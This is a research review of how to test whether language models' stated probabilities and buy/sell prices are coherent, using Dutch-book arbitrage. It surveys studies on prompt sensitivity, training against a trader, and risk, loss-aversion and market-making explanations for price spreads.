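A researcher can check whether a model's prices are consistent without knowing the right answers, which are needed to check whether its ranges are wide enough. If a trader can combine the prices into bets that win whatever happens, at least one price must be wrong. Almost all the evidence comes from single probabilities rather than pairs of buy and sell prices. It still matters for spreads because it shows how wide they would have to be to prevent a sure loss, and how much a model's price for one claim changes with the wording of the question.

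### Finding the most profitable bets

Suppose a model states probabilities for several events, and the researcher knows how the events are logically related. The trader treats each probability *p*ᵢ as a price and chooses a stake *b*ᵢ, which is positive for buying tickets and negative for selling them. If outcome *j* occurs, the trader's profit is

the sum over events of *b*ᵢ × (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ),

where *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A linear program finds the stakes that make the profit in the worst outcome as large as possible. The sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1. Without that limit the answer would be either zero or infinite, because the trader could scale up any winning set of bets forever.

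Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return, measured in standard deviations:

| Return | Stated price | Trader's bet | Nearest coherent price (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buys 1/3 of a ticket | 0.4111 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buys 1/3 of a ticket | 0.3944 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sells 1/3 of a ticket | 0.8056 |

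The first two ranges together make up the third, so the tickets the trader buys pay exactly what it owes on the ticket it sells. It spends 0.2611, receives 0.2722 and keeps 0.011, whatever the stock does.

That profit is also the distance *d* from the stated prices to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single price. The profit can't be larger than *d*. If the nearest coherent prices were the true probabilities, the trader's expected profit would be at most *d* per unit staked, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed an expected one. The trader can also reach *d*. Whatever the true probabilities are, some stated price is wrong by at least *d*, so a trader who knew them could expect to make at least *d* by putting its whole stake on that event. By the minimax theorem, a trader who has to bet without knowing the probabilities can guarantee just as much.

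The guaranteed profit is easy to calculate when there are only two prices. If the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 1.10, the profit is half the excess over 1, or 0.05 per unit staked. If a claim has a price of 0.60 under one wording and 0.50 under another, the profit is half the difference, also 0.05.

In an earlier measure, from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024), the trader bets against a market maker with a logarithmic pricing rule. This measure is more sensitive to contradictions near 0 and 1, whereas the linear program gives the same result for prices of 0.01 and 0.03 on the same claim as for prices of 0.49 and 0.51.

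### Fifteen models and the stock market

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposed using the linear program to evaluate language models, and Andrews and Sarkar did so. They showed models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges and their combinations make 14 events, and the model answered each question in a separate conversation. The main sample had 100 stock-days from August to December 2025.

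GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the 15 models. Its prices allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, and at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed an average of 0.199.

Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. This is partly because nobody can predict much about a stock's next daily return. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster using only that distribution would score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The models would probably differ more in accuracy on questions where knowledge helps. Even so, more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

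The size of the profit depends on which events the researcher asks about, and adding events can only raise it. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets with the same number of events but different logical links between them. One extra link raised the profit by about 0.001 for questions about two stocks and 0.002 for questions about two days. These are large increases for GPT-OSS-120B, for which the average profit in the main test was 0.002.

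Because the method doesn't need outcomes, it also works for distant events. On questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was 0.007 to 0.008.

### Coffee, phone batteries and gut feelings

Andrews and Sarkar tested how GPT-OSS-120B's prices changed when the prompt included one of seven notes from the person asking. None of the notes should have made the forecasts contradict each other, but most significantly increased the guaranteed profit, in some cases about tenfold. The largest effects came from a note that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" and one expressing optimism about the stock. Mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% also made the prices less coherent.

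Pulling both prices toward the same number would be enough to cause this. Suppose a model would normally price a claim at 0.40 and its negation at 0.60, and a note moves both a tenth of the way toward 0.70. The prices become 0.43 and 0.61, which sum to 1.04, so a trader can guarantee 0.02. If these were buy prices, the negation rule would give a spread of −0.04.

Coherence improved when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. But it got much worse when the prompt gave other useful information, either a forecasting procedure based on counting those same returns or the company's name and a news headline.

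The contradictions shrank to about the size of rounding errors when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that models can forecast more coherently when prompted to reason across related events. But a model that sees all the events can also adjust its numbers until they add up, without knowing any more about the stock. This is another reason to ask for the buy and sell prices separately, since asking for both in a single reply could hide a disagreement between them.

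Randomness explains little of the incoherence. When the researchers asked each question five times, 95% of the questions got the same answer every time, and averaging the repeats reduced the incoherence only modestly. For those questions, an interval from the lowest to the highest of the five answers would have zero width, even though the model's prices for related events contradicted each other.

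### One claim in two formats

Dragonevskiy measured guaranteed profits on four small open models, using the probabilities of their first answer tokens as prices. The test had 600 groups of logically related claims, some about real capitals, mountains and rivers and some about invented things. The table compares prices from a single question format with prices for the same claim posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English.

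| Model | One format: median profit | Two formats: mean profit | Two formats: claims with profit above 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The profit is half the difference between the two prices, so the 1.5B model's prices for the same claim were about 0.30 apart on average, and the 7B model's about 0.13. The 7B model's two prices differed by more than 0.50 for one claim in eight. The formats also differ in language, so ordinary rewording might have a smaller effect.

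The medians for a single format don't reflect a problem with negation. For pairs of a claim and its negation, the median guaranteed profit against the 1.5B model was 0.47 in the Russian format. The maximum is 0.50, which a trader can guarantee only if the model is certain that both are true or certain that both are false. A spread calculated from such a model's buy prices for the claim and its negation would be close to 1 or −1 for reasons unrelated to ignorance. At 7B, the median profit was 0.04 in Russian and 0.11 in English.

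The 7B model contradicted itself mostly on a few subjects. On negations and paraphrases, the median profit was zero for capitals and for who is older, but 0.43 for which mountain is higher and 0.48 for which river is longer. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model's prices are unstable where it isn't sure of the facts. If so, instability could be a sign of ignorance. But the 3B model's medians were zero on all these subjects, even though it is unlikely to know more about mountains or rivers than the 7B model.

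Dragonevskiy also offers an explanation for why training on text could produce such differences. In a hypothetical corpus by two equally prolific authors, one always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. Each writes in a characteristic style 80% of the time and in the other's style otherwise. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.80 in the first style and 0.20 in the second. A trader who buys one ticket for 20 cents and sells one for 80 cents is certain to make 60 cents. More training data wouldn't remove the difference, because both probabilities predict the text correctly. Style is evidence of who is writing in the corpus, but a user's choice of wording isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but, as Dragonevskiy notes, doesn't test it.

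### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5B model to reduce the profit of the best possible trader, who could bet on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats. In the first version, the model learned only from this penalty and from facts with known answers. The median negation profit fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on facts alone, but in two of the four runs the prices became coherent but lost accuracy. This collapse took two forms, with prices either all close to 0.50 or extreme and consistent with each other but mostly unrelated to the facts.

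A second version added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on claims whose truth the trainers knew:

| 1.5B model | Claim and negation: median profit | Two formats: mean profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Eight of the ten runs with all three parts met the stability criteria. On new facts, these models were right 85% of the time, compared with 83% for models trained only on facts. Calibration alone reduced contradictions between claims and their negations but not between formats, so the improvement between formats came from the trader.

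The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, where it halved the profit from trading between formats. Most of its effect on negations carried over to a wording not used in training. At 7B, one of four runs collapsed on factual questions. Four more runs with either a weaker trader penalty or a stronger calibration term did not collapse, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

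Real text doesn't list which claims are logically related, so a trader would have to work that out. Dragonevskiy tested a simple version of this task by giving a small neural network an unlabelled mixture of real opportunities and decoys. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the real ones, up from about half.

### Coherent and wrong

Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

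The 7B model's low profits within one format were partly due to its extreme prices. A later check by Dragonevskiy showed that the model was nearly certain about almost everything. Even for the type of claim where it was least certain, about nine in ten of its prices were within about 0.05 of 0 or 1. Such prices leave a trader almost nothing to exploit unless they contradict each other. SmolLM3 behaved more sensibly and was much more confident about real things than about invented ones. Reports of a low guaranteed profit should therefore include a measure of how extreme the prices are.

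Making prices coherent improves their Brier score, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose a model prices a claim at 0.70 and its negation at 0.40. The nearest coherent prices are 0.65 and 0.35. If the claim is true, the total penalty falls from 0.250 to 0.245, and if it is false, from 0.850 to 0.845. The penalty falls either way, but its size depends mostly on whether the model favoured the right side.

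The result is less favourable when measured by accuracy. When Dragonevskiy adjusted the untrained 1.5B model's prices to the nearest coherent ones, accuracy rose from 53% to 61% for claims paired with their negations. For differently worded versions of the same claim, accuracy fell from 50% to 47%, which can happen when averaging a right answer with a wrong one makes both wrong.

Dragonevskiy acknowledges other limits. The method does nothing about factual errors that are consistent with each other, since a trader can't make a guaranteed profit from a "coherent flat-earther". Reading prices from the first token is fragile. The training and test claims came from the same template families, and the training experiments covered only models up to 7B. Dragonevskiy set the success criteria before each experiment but recorded them in the project's own files rather than an external registry.

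### How wide would the spreads have to be?

Small contradictions in a model's prices need not allow a guaranteed profit if the model quotes separate buy and sell prices. A trader has to buy at the model's sell prices and sell at its buy prices, so each trade costs more. The model avoids sure loss if there is a coherent set of prices in which each price lies within the model's corresponding interval. For single prices, the linear program already gives the distance to the nearest coherent set. If that distance is *d*, centering an interval of width 2*d* on every price is enough to remove the guaranteed profit.

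In the stock example, *d* is 0.011, so spreads of about 0.022 are enough to prevent a guaranteed profit. The trader now pays 0.4111 and 0.3944 for the two parts and receives 0.8056 for the whole, and so makes no profit. By the same calculation, GPT-OSS-120B would need an average spread of about 0.004 in the main test, and Mistral Small 3.2 would need about 0.40.

A model could meet this requirement even if its spreads didn't reflect how uncertain it is about each claim. It could widen every spread by the same margin, or quote a buy price of 0 and a sell price of 1 for every claim. The linear program can detect spreads that are too narrow for the model's prices to be consistent with each other, but not spreads that are too wide or that are wide on the wrong claims.

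### Stated spread or range across wordings?

A spread from a single prompt can miss the kind of instability that Dragonevskiy found. Suppose a model offers to buy a claim at 0.68 and sell it at 0.72 under one wording, but to buy at 0.48 and sell at 0.52 under another. Each spread is only 0.04, so a researcher who tried one wording would conclude that the model has a lot of information about the claim. But a trader could buy at 0.52 under the second wording, sell at 0.68 under the first, and make a guaranteed 0.16. To prevent this without moving the midpoints, the two spreads would have to add up to at least 0.40, for example 0.20 each.

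It is unclear how often this happens with current models. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two equivalent ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of answers had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. A high correlation doesn't rule out a guaranteed profit, because if one wording always lowered the price by 0.10, the correlation would be perfect and the trader would still gain 0.05 per unit staked. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was more robust to changes in the prompt that asks for the answer (0.986) than to changes in the prompt that asks for the confidence (0.913). Models of 32B parameters or fewer had more trouble.

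The response format can matter more than the choice of words. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single probability, extreme probabilities became less common in all 15 combinations of model and settings, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies of prompt effects usually change the answer as well as the confidence in it. Tickets avoid this problem because the claim stays the same.

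A researcher could use the instability to measure uncertainty, by asking for a price under several equivalent wordings and subtracting the lowest price from the highest. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested a related idea on answers rather than prices. With GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, disagreement among six answers to one wording predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC rose to 0.85 with one answer to each of six paraphrases. On another dataset, it rose only from 0.67 to 0.70.

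Cox and colleagues call the variation between paraphrases epistemic and the variation among answers to the same paraphrase aleatoric. But when they took three answers to each of four paraphrases, the two kinds of variation predicted errors on the trivia questions equally well (both 0.87). The benefit of paraphrasing seems to come from sampling more varied prompts rather than from isolating the model's ignorance. For Llama 2 before instruction tuning, paraphrasing made almost no difference.

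*What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses a model's guesses about the direction of statistical effects to help predict outcomes such as income. Weighting the guesses by their variation across paraphrases also worked better than weighting them by token entropy, with an average AUC of 0.714 compared with 0.661. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) instead attributes differences between phrasings to ambiguity in the input and measures gaps in knowledge separately, though it acknowledges that different sources of uncertainty can overlap. If the wordings differ slightly in meaning, a model that knows the subject well should give different prices, so different prices would not necessarily indicate a gap in knowledge.

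Nobody appears to have compared a model's stated spread with the range of its answers across equivalent wordings of a question. Yang and colleagues came closest by comparing stated intervals with the range over five runs of one model. But those runs used the same wording, and GPT-OSS-120B's identical answers suggest that repeating a question can miss contradictions that other questions reveal. They also included a method that generates clarifications of the question, but these change its meaning.

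Either the spread or the range can be large while the other is small. A model that quotes 0 and 1 for an unfamiliar coin under every wording has the widest possible spread and a range of zero. Another model might quote 0.50 for both prices under every wording, and neither measure would show that it lacks information about the coin. Training against a trader could also make the range less useful, because it trains the model to give the same price in each format whether or not it has the information to answer.

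## What besides ignorance moves or reverses the spread?

Even a spread that stays the same under every wording may have nothing to do with ignorance. An agent can know exactly how likely a claim is and still quote two prices because it dislikes risk or hopes to profit from trading. Other habits push the selling price below the buying price, which would hide a spread caused by ignorance. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from studies of people, or of models that price goods or choose between gambles.

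### Risk aversion

Suppose an agent has $1 and logarithmic utility, so that it minds halving its money as much as it likes doubling it. It can bet on a coin it knows to be fair. If it buys a ticket on heads at price *b*, it ends up with 2 − *b* after heads and 1 − *b* after tails. Its expected utility stays the same when

(2 − *b*)(1 − *b*) = 1,

which gives a buy price of 0.382. The agent can also sell a ticket short, meaning that it issues one it doesn't already own. If it does this at price *s*, it ends up with *s* after heads and 1 + *s* after tails. It breaks even when *s*(1 + *s*) = 1, so its sell price is 0.618. The spread is 0.236, although the agent has nothing left to learn about the coin's chances.

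| Wealth | Buys at | Sells a ticket it owns at | Sells short at | Spread (short sale − purchase) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.618 | 0.236 |
| $2 | 0.438 | 0.449 | 0.562 | 0.123 |
| $10 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.025 |

For a claim with known probability *p* and an agent with *W* dollars, the spread is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/*W*. With $10, the spread is 0.025 for a fair coin and 0.009 for a claim that is 90% likely. The numerator is the variance of the ticket's payoff, so this spread measures aleatoric uncertainty. A model that quoted these prices would fail the test of adding known randomness. But its spreads could still seem to predict errors well, because they would be widest on claims closest to even odds, where the model is wrong most often.

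In Walley's theory, the sell price is the price of a short sale. A prompt that begins "You own this ticket" elicits an owner's price instead. Selling a ticket you own removes risk, so risk aversion lowers the price you would accept. As the third column shows, an agent with $1 and a ticket on heads would sell the ticket for 0.414, which is below its expected value. Using that price here would make the spread look like 0.032 instead of 0.236.

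Whether language models are risk-averse seems to depend on whether they calculate expected values. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds. With reasoning on, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value passed the sure sum. Models without reasoning often barely responded to expected value, so a ladder of offers would not reveal a clear price for them. In *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept seven models from calculating. They told the open models to answer without reasoning, and let GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but not compute expected values. All seven came out risk-averse.

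### Losses that count double

Prospect theory, a standard model of how people choose between gambles, adds loss aversion. Suppose an agent minds losing a dollar twice as much as it likes gaining one. It buys a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads only if 1 − *b* is at least 2*b*, so its buy price is 1/3. By the same reasoning, its sell price is 2/3. Per dollar of payout, these prices don't depend on the agent's wealth or the size of the ticket, whereas the spread caused by risk aversion over total wealth nearly vanishes when the bet is small.

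Wang and colleagues estimated each model's loss aversion, λ, and a curvature, σ, which is 1 for an agent that values every extra dollar equally. In their version of the theory, the buy price for a fair coin is 1/(1 + λ^(1/σ)), and the sell price is 1 minus that. They didn't ask for prices, but their estimates imply the following:

| | λ | σ | Implied buy price | Implied sell price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
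| People (earlier study) | 2.63 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.00 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

If these numbers carried over to tickets, GPT-5-mini's prices for a fair coin would suggest almost total ignorance, and Mistral-7B's buy and sell prices would be reversed. But the numbers are unreliable. Only seven of the 35 gambles involved losses, and GPT-5-mini's round 4.00 may be the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. The theory fit two of the other three models poorly, and the third had an implausible λ of 0.01. When Qwen3-4B could reason freely in *Sparks of Rationality*, it showed little sign of loss aversion.

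### What people ask and what they pay

People usually ask more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In a 1990 experiment, the median owner of a coffee mug wanted $7.12 for it, and the median buyer offered $2.87. *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites these figures and gives the usual explanation that buyers count the money as a loss and so offer less, while sellers count the mug as a loss and so ask for more. The paper also proves that if loss aversion is constant, changing the size of the transaction does not make the gap disappear.

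Unlike mugs, lottery tickets have probabilities. For *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,000 American adults, who bought and sold tickets with a known 50% chance of the higher prize and could win real money. The average selling price was 90% of the ticket's expected value, and the average buying price was 68%. For a ticket that pays $1 or nothing, those prices would be 0.45 and 0.34. The spread of 0.11 does not reflect ignorance of the odds, and the interval does not contain the true probability of 0.50. Both prices may be low because the sellers owned their tickets, as in the example with logarithmic utility.

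People varied a lot around the averages: 58% asked more for a ticket than they would pay for it, 12% gave equal prices and 30% reversed the prices, asking less than they would pay. Some of that 30% comes from rounding in the price lists, and other ways of coding the answers bring it down to as little as 15%. But carelessness doesn't explain all the reversals, since someone who reversed the prices of one ticket had a 65% chance of reversing those of the other. Practice doesn't seem to reduce reversals much. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, reanalysed an experiment in which 175 people took part in six rounds of auctions and saw the market price after each one. In every round, between 30% and 39% of them reversed their prices.

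People's buying and selling prices were also almost unrelated, even though someone who paid a lot for one ticket usually paid a lot for the other, and selling prices were similarly consistent. Loss aversion, measured with gambles, didn't predict the gap between the two prices. Chapman and colleagues think "Cautious Utility" is one of the theories that fit best. In this theory, people aren't sure what a thing is worth to them, so they pay no more than the lowest value they consider possible and sell for no less than the highest. This is close to Walley's account of two prices, except that people are unsure of the ticket's value rather than the odds.

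A spread is useful only if it also widens when people don't know the odds, and the evidence on this conflicts. In *Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept for Risky and Ambiguous Lotteries*, Eisenberger and Weber (1995) collected buying, selling and short-selling prices for lotteries with known and unknown odds. People clearly treated the two kinds of lottery differently, but the ratio of selling to buying price was about the same for both. If the ratio is fixed and people pay less when the odds are unknown, the spread shrinks. With a ratio of 1.5, for example, prices of 0.40 and 0.60 might fall to 0.30 and 0.45, narrowing the spread from 0.20 to 0.15.

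*Pricing risk and ambiguity* reports the opposite result, a bigger gap under unknown odds than under known odds. The size of the difference depended on whether people judged the two kinds of lottery side by side, and on whether they acted only as buyers or only as sellers. In a third experiment, *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* found that the gap generally grew both with uncertainty about an item's value and with uncertainty about the outcome. The second effect is a problem because chance isn't supposed to affect the spread. These studies don't show that people's buying and selling prices separate ignorance from risk. This matters for language models because they learned much of what they know about trade from text that people wrote.

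### Models that sell too cheaply

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* used 30,000 questions to test 20 models from 2024 for 30 biases, including the endowment effect. It found each bias in at least some of the models, but the test is now mainly of historical interest.

*Sparks of Rationality* found a large reversal, of the kind that would guarantee a loss on a ticket. For a set of small items such as a mug, a notebook and an umbrella, Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 on average but sell for $5.17. The researchers suspected that the model read the selling question as a wish to get rid of the item, so they tried two other wordings. When the prompt said outright that the owner wanted to get rid of it, the selling price fell to $3.84. When the item was a gift that someone else had asked to buy, the selling price was $4.13, still far below the buying price.

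They suggest that training to be helpful has taught models to name a fair price rather than hold out for a good one. Alternatively, the model may recall shop prices when it buys and second-hand prices when it sells. Either explanation would make sense for a mug, but neither applies to a ticket, whose value depends only on how likely the claim is. A model that works out the ticket's expected value has no reason to sell it for less than it would pay. The items included a raffle ticket, but the published averages don't show its prices separately.

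If the habit carried over, it would hide ignorance. Qwen3-4B's selling price was about two thirds of its buying price. Suppose a model's honest prices for a claim are 0.50 to buy and 0.70 to sell, and the habit lowers the selling price by a third, to 0.47. The spread becomes −0.03, and a researcher who treats negative spreads as zero would conclude that the model has no uncertainty about the odds. Because the habit lowers high prices more than low ones, it would also distort comparisons between likely and unlikely claims.

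### Quoting like a market maker

Market makers are professional traders who post a price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell, and profit from the difference. In *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, Feil and Nendel (2026) work out the best quotes for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The market maker in their model knows the current probability exactly and still quotes two prices. A wider gap between the prices earns more per trade but attracts fewer trades.

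In a simplified version, the probability is 0.50 and the chance that someone accepts a quote falls linearly from 100% at 0.50 to zero at 0.30 and 0.70. A quote *x* away from 0.50 earns *x*(1 − *x*/0.20) on average, which is highest at *x* = 0.10. The best quotes are therefore 0.40 and 0.60, and the 0.20 spread between them reflects other traders' impatience rather than anything about the event.

Feil and Nendel's market maker also charges for the risk of holding contracts until the event is settled. That risk matters less when the price is near 0 or 1, which is one more reason for spreads to depend on the midpoint. If the market maker already holds many contracts, it lowers its quotes to sell some, which moves the midpoint even though the probability hasn't changed.

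Better-informed traders widen the quotes further. *Imprecise Probability I*, a forum post, argues that the spread measures how adversarial a situation is, and gives the example of a company's earnings call, when traders expect others to have private information. Suppose that one trader in five knows whether a claim is true and the rest buy or sell at random. If the claim is true, 60% of traders buy, and if it is false, 40% do. A market maker that starts at 0.50 should raise its probability to 0.60 when someone wants to buy and lower it to 0.40 when someone wants to sell, so it breaks even by selling at 0.60 and buying at 0.40. With two informed traders in five, the break-even prices would be 0.70 and 0.30.

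The same post mentions bets that may never be settled. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever establish the answer, and tickets on the claim and its negation both pay nothing in that case, the two tickets together are worth at most $0.90. A model that prices them correctly will seem to have a spread of 0.10.

No published study seems to have tested whether a model quotes a wider spread on claims when a prompt tells it to act as a market maker. It very likely does, because the textbooks and trading manuals in its training data recommend doing so.

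### Choices that don't follow beliefs

All the causes so far assume that a model has a belief and turns it into prices in some regular way. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* suggests that small models often don't. It tested six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models on 200 short case descriptions. The models first gave a probability for each case with no payoffs mentioned. In new conversations, they saw the same facts with payoffs attached, gave a probability again and chose an action. The payoffs were presented in eight forms, including a bet and a trade.

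When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. Adding payoffs also changed the stated probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation between replies. Such shifts could create a spread even when a model starts with a single probability rather than a range. For example, if a model gives a claim a 60% probability, but the buying question lowers that to 50% and the selling question raises it to 70%, its prices will be 0.50 and 0.70.

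Reasoning before answering cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for the three strongest models, but it didn't reliably keep the probabilities stable. Fine-tuning helped with both problems, though less when the stakes were presented in ways the model hadn't seen in training. It also works against two-sided confidence, because it rewards acting whenever the probability is above the break-even point and holding back otherwise. A model that learned this perfectly would buy at any price below its single probability, sell at any price above it and have no spread.

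Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they replaced numerical probabilities with words. They offered models a choice between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described only as "likely", "possible" or "uncertain", and looked for the stated chance at which a model chose each option equally often. For GPT-5-mini, "likely" was equivalent to a 50% chance, although people in an earlier study took it to mean about 80%. "Possible" and "uncertain" were equivalent to less than 5%, the lowest stated chance offered. Using such words in the original gambles changed most models' estimated loss aversion and probability weighting.

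Wang and colleagues treat these switching points as the probabilities that models attach to the words, but they are closer to buy prices. A model that thinks "uncertain" could mean anything from 0 to 100%, and judges bets by their worst case, would also prefer a definite 5% chance. This reading is plausible because in *Sparks of Rationality*, most models almost always chose to bet on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls rather than one with an unknown mix. To tell the two readings apart, a researcher could offer a bet that pays $1 if an "uncertain" event does *not* happen. A model that takes the word to mean 4% should value that bet at about 96 cents, while a cautious model should again value it at very little.

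### Controls

Some of these causes disappear with a better prompt. It can give the model $10,000 and offer it a $1 ticket, which cuts the spread of an agent with logarithmic utility to 0.000025 for a fair coin. It should not give the model a job or mention any feelings, since Qwen3-4B refused almost every gamble when told to act afraid. A prompt along these lines would cover most of the points:

> You have $10,000 and no tickets, and you value every extra dollar equally. A ticket pays $1 if the claim below is true and nothing if it is false. If nobody can establish whether the claim is true, you get your money back. A computer that knows nothing about the claim will draw a price at random. You will buy one ticket if that price is no higher than your maximum. What is the most you are willing to pay?

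We can rule out the endowment effect and its reversal if we get the sell price by asking the same question about the negation in a separate conversation. This doesn't rule out risk aversion, because the agent with $1 pays 0.382 for heads and 0.382 for tails, so the two prices still add up to 0.236 less than 1.

Telling the model to be neutral about risk may remove the spread along with the risk aversion. For example, a model told to "maximise your expected profit" may settle on one probability and use it for both prices. The prompt above specifies only how much the model values money. A researcher could test a version that also tells the model to buy only if the price is good under every probability it considers reasonable.

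The most useful control is a set of tickets with known odds. The simplest way to use them is to subtract their spread from the claim's, though this can mismeasure ignorance even in simple cases. If a model's spread is 0.30 for a claim and 0.10 for a marble drawn from a bag with the same midpoint, the remaining 0.20 might be ignorance. But suppose an agent weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, thinks a claim's probability is anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, and judges bets by their worst case. It pays 0.18 for the claim and 0.18 for the negation, so its spread is 0.65. Its spread for a fair coin is 0.33. The difference is 0.31, although the agent's probability interval is 0.40 wide.

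Matching works better than subtracting. The researcher asks what the model would pay for tickets with known chances of 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, then finds the known chance that has the same price as the claim. The agent in the example pays 0.18 for a 30% chance, so its prices for the claim and its negation both translate to 0.30. The claim's upper probability is therefore 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, which recovers the full width of 0.40. The method also corrects for bids that are consistently a few cents too low, and the same set of known tickets can be used for every claim as long as the model and prompt stay the same.

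Matching doesn't correct for the model's caution about unknown odds in particular. Correcting for that requires an urn with partly known contents, as in Abdellaoui and colleagues' experiments. In *Separating the effects of beliefs and attitudes on pricing under ambiguity*, Li and Wilde (2021) split the discount people applied to an uncertain asset into parts due to beliefs, attitudes to risk and attitudes to unknown odds. The part due to attitudes to unknown odds was the largest when the odds were very unclear.

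Matching also assumes that a model treats a claim in words the same way it treats a numerical chance, but Wang and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. A researcher can test the assumption with events whose chances are known but not stated as percentages in the prompt, such as drawing a heart from a full deck or rolling a five or six with one die. If the translated spreads for these events aren't close to zero, the spreads for ordinary claims can't be taken at face value.
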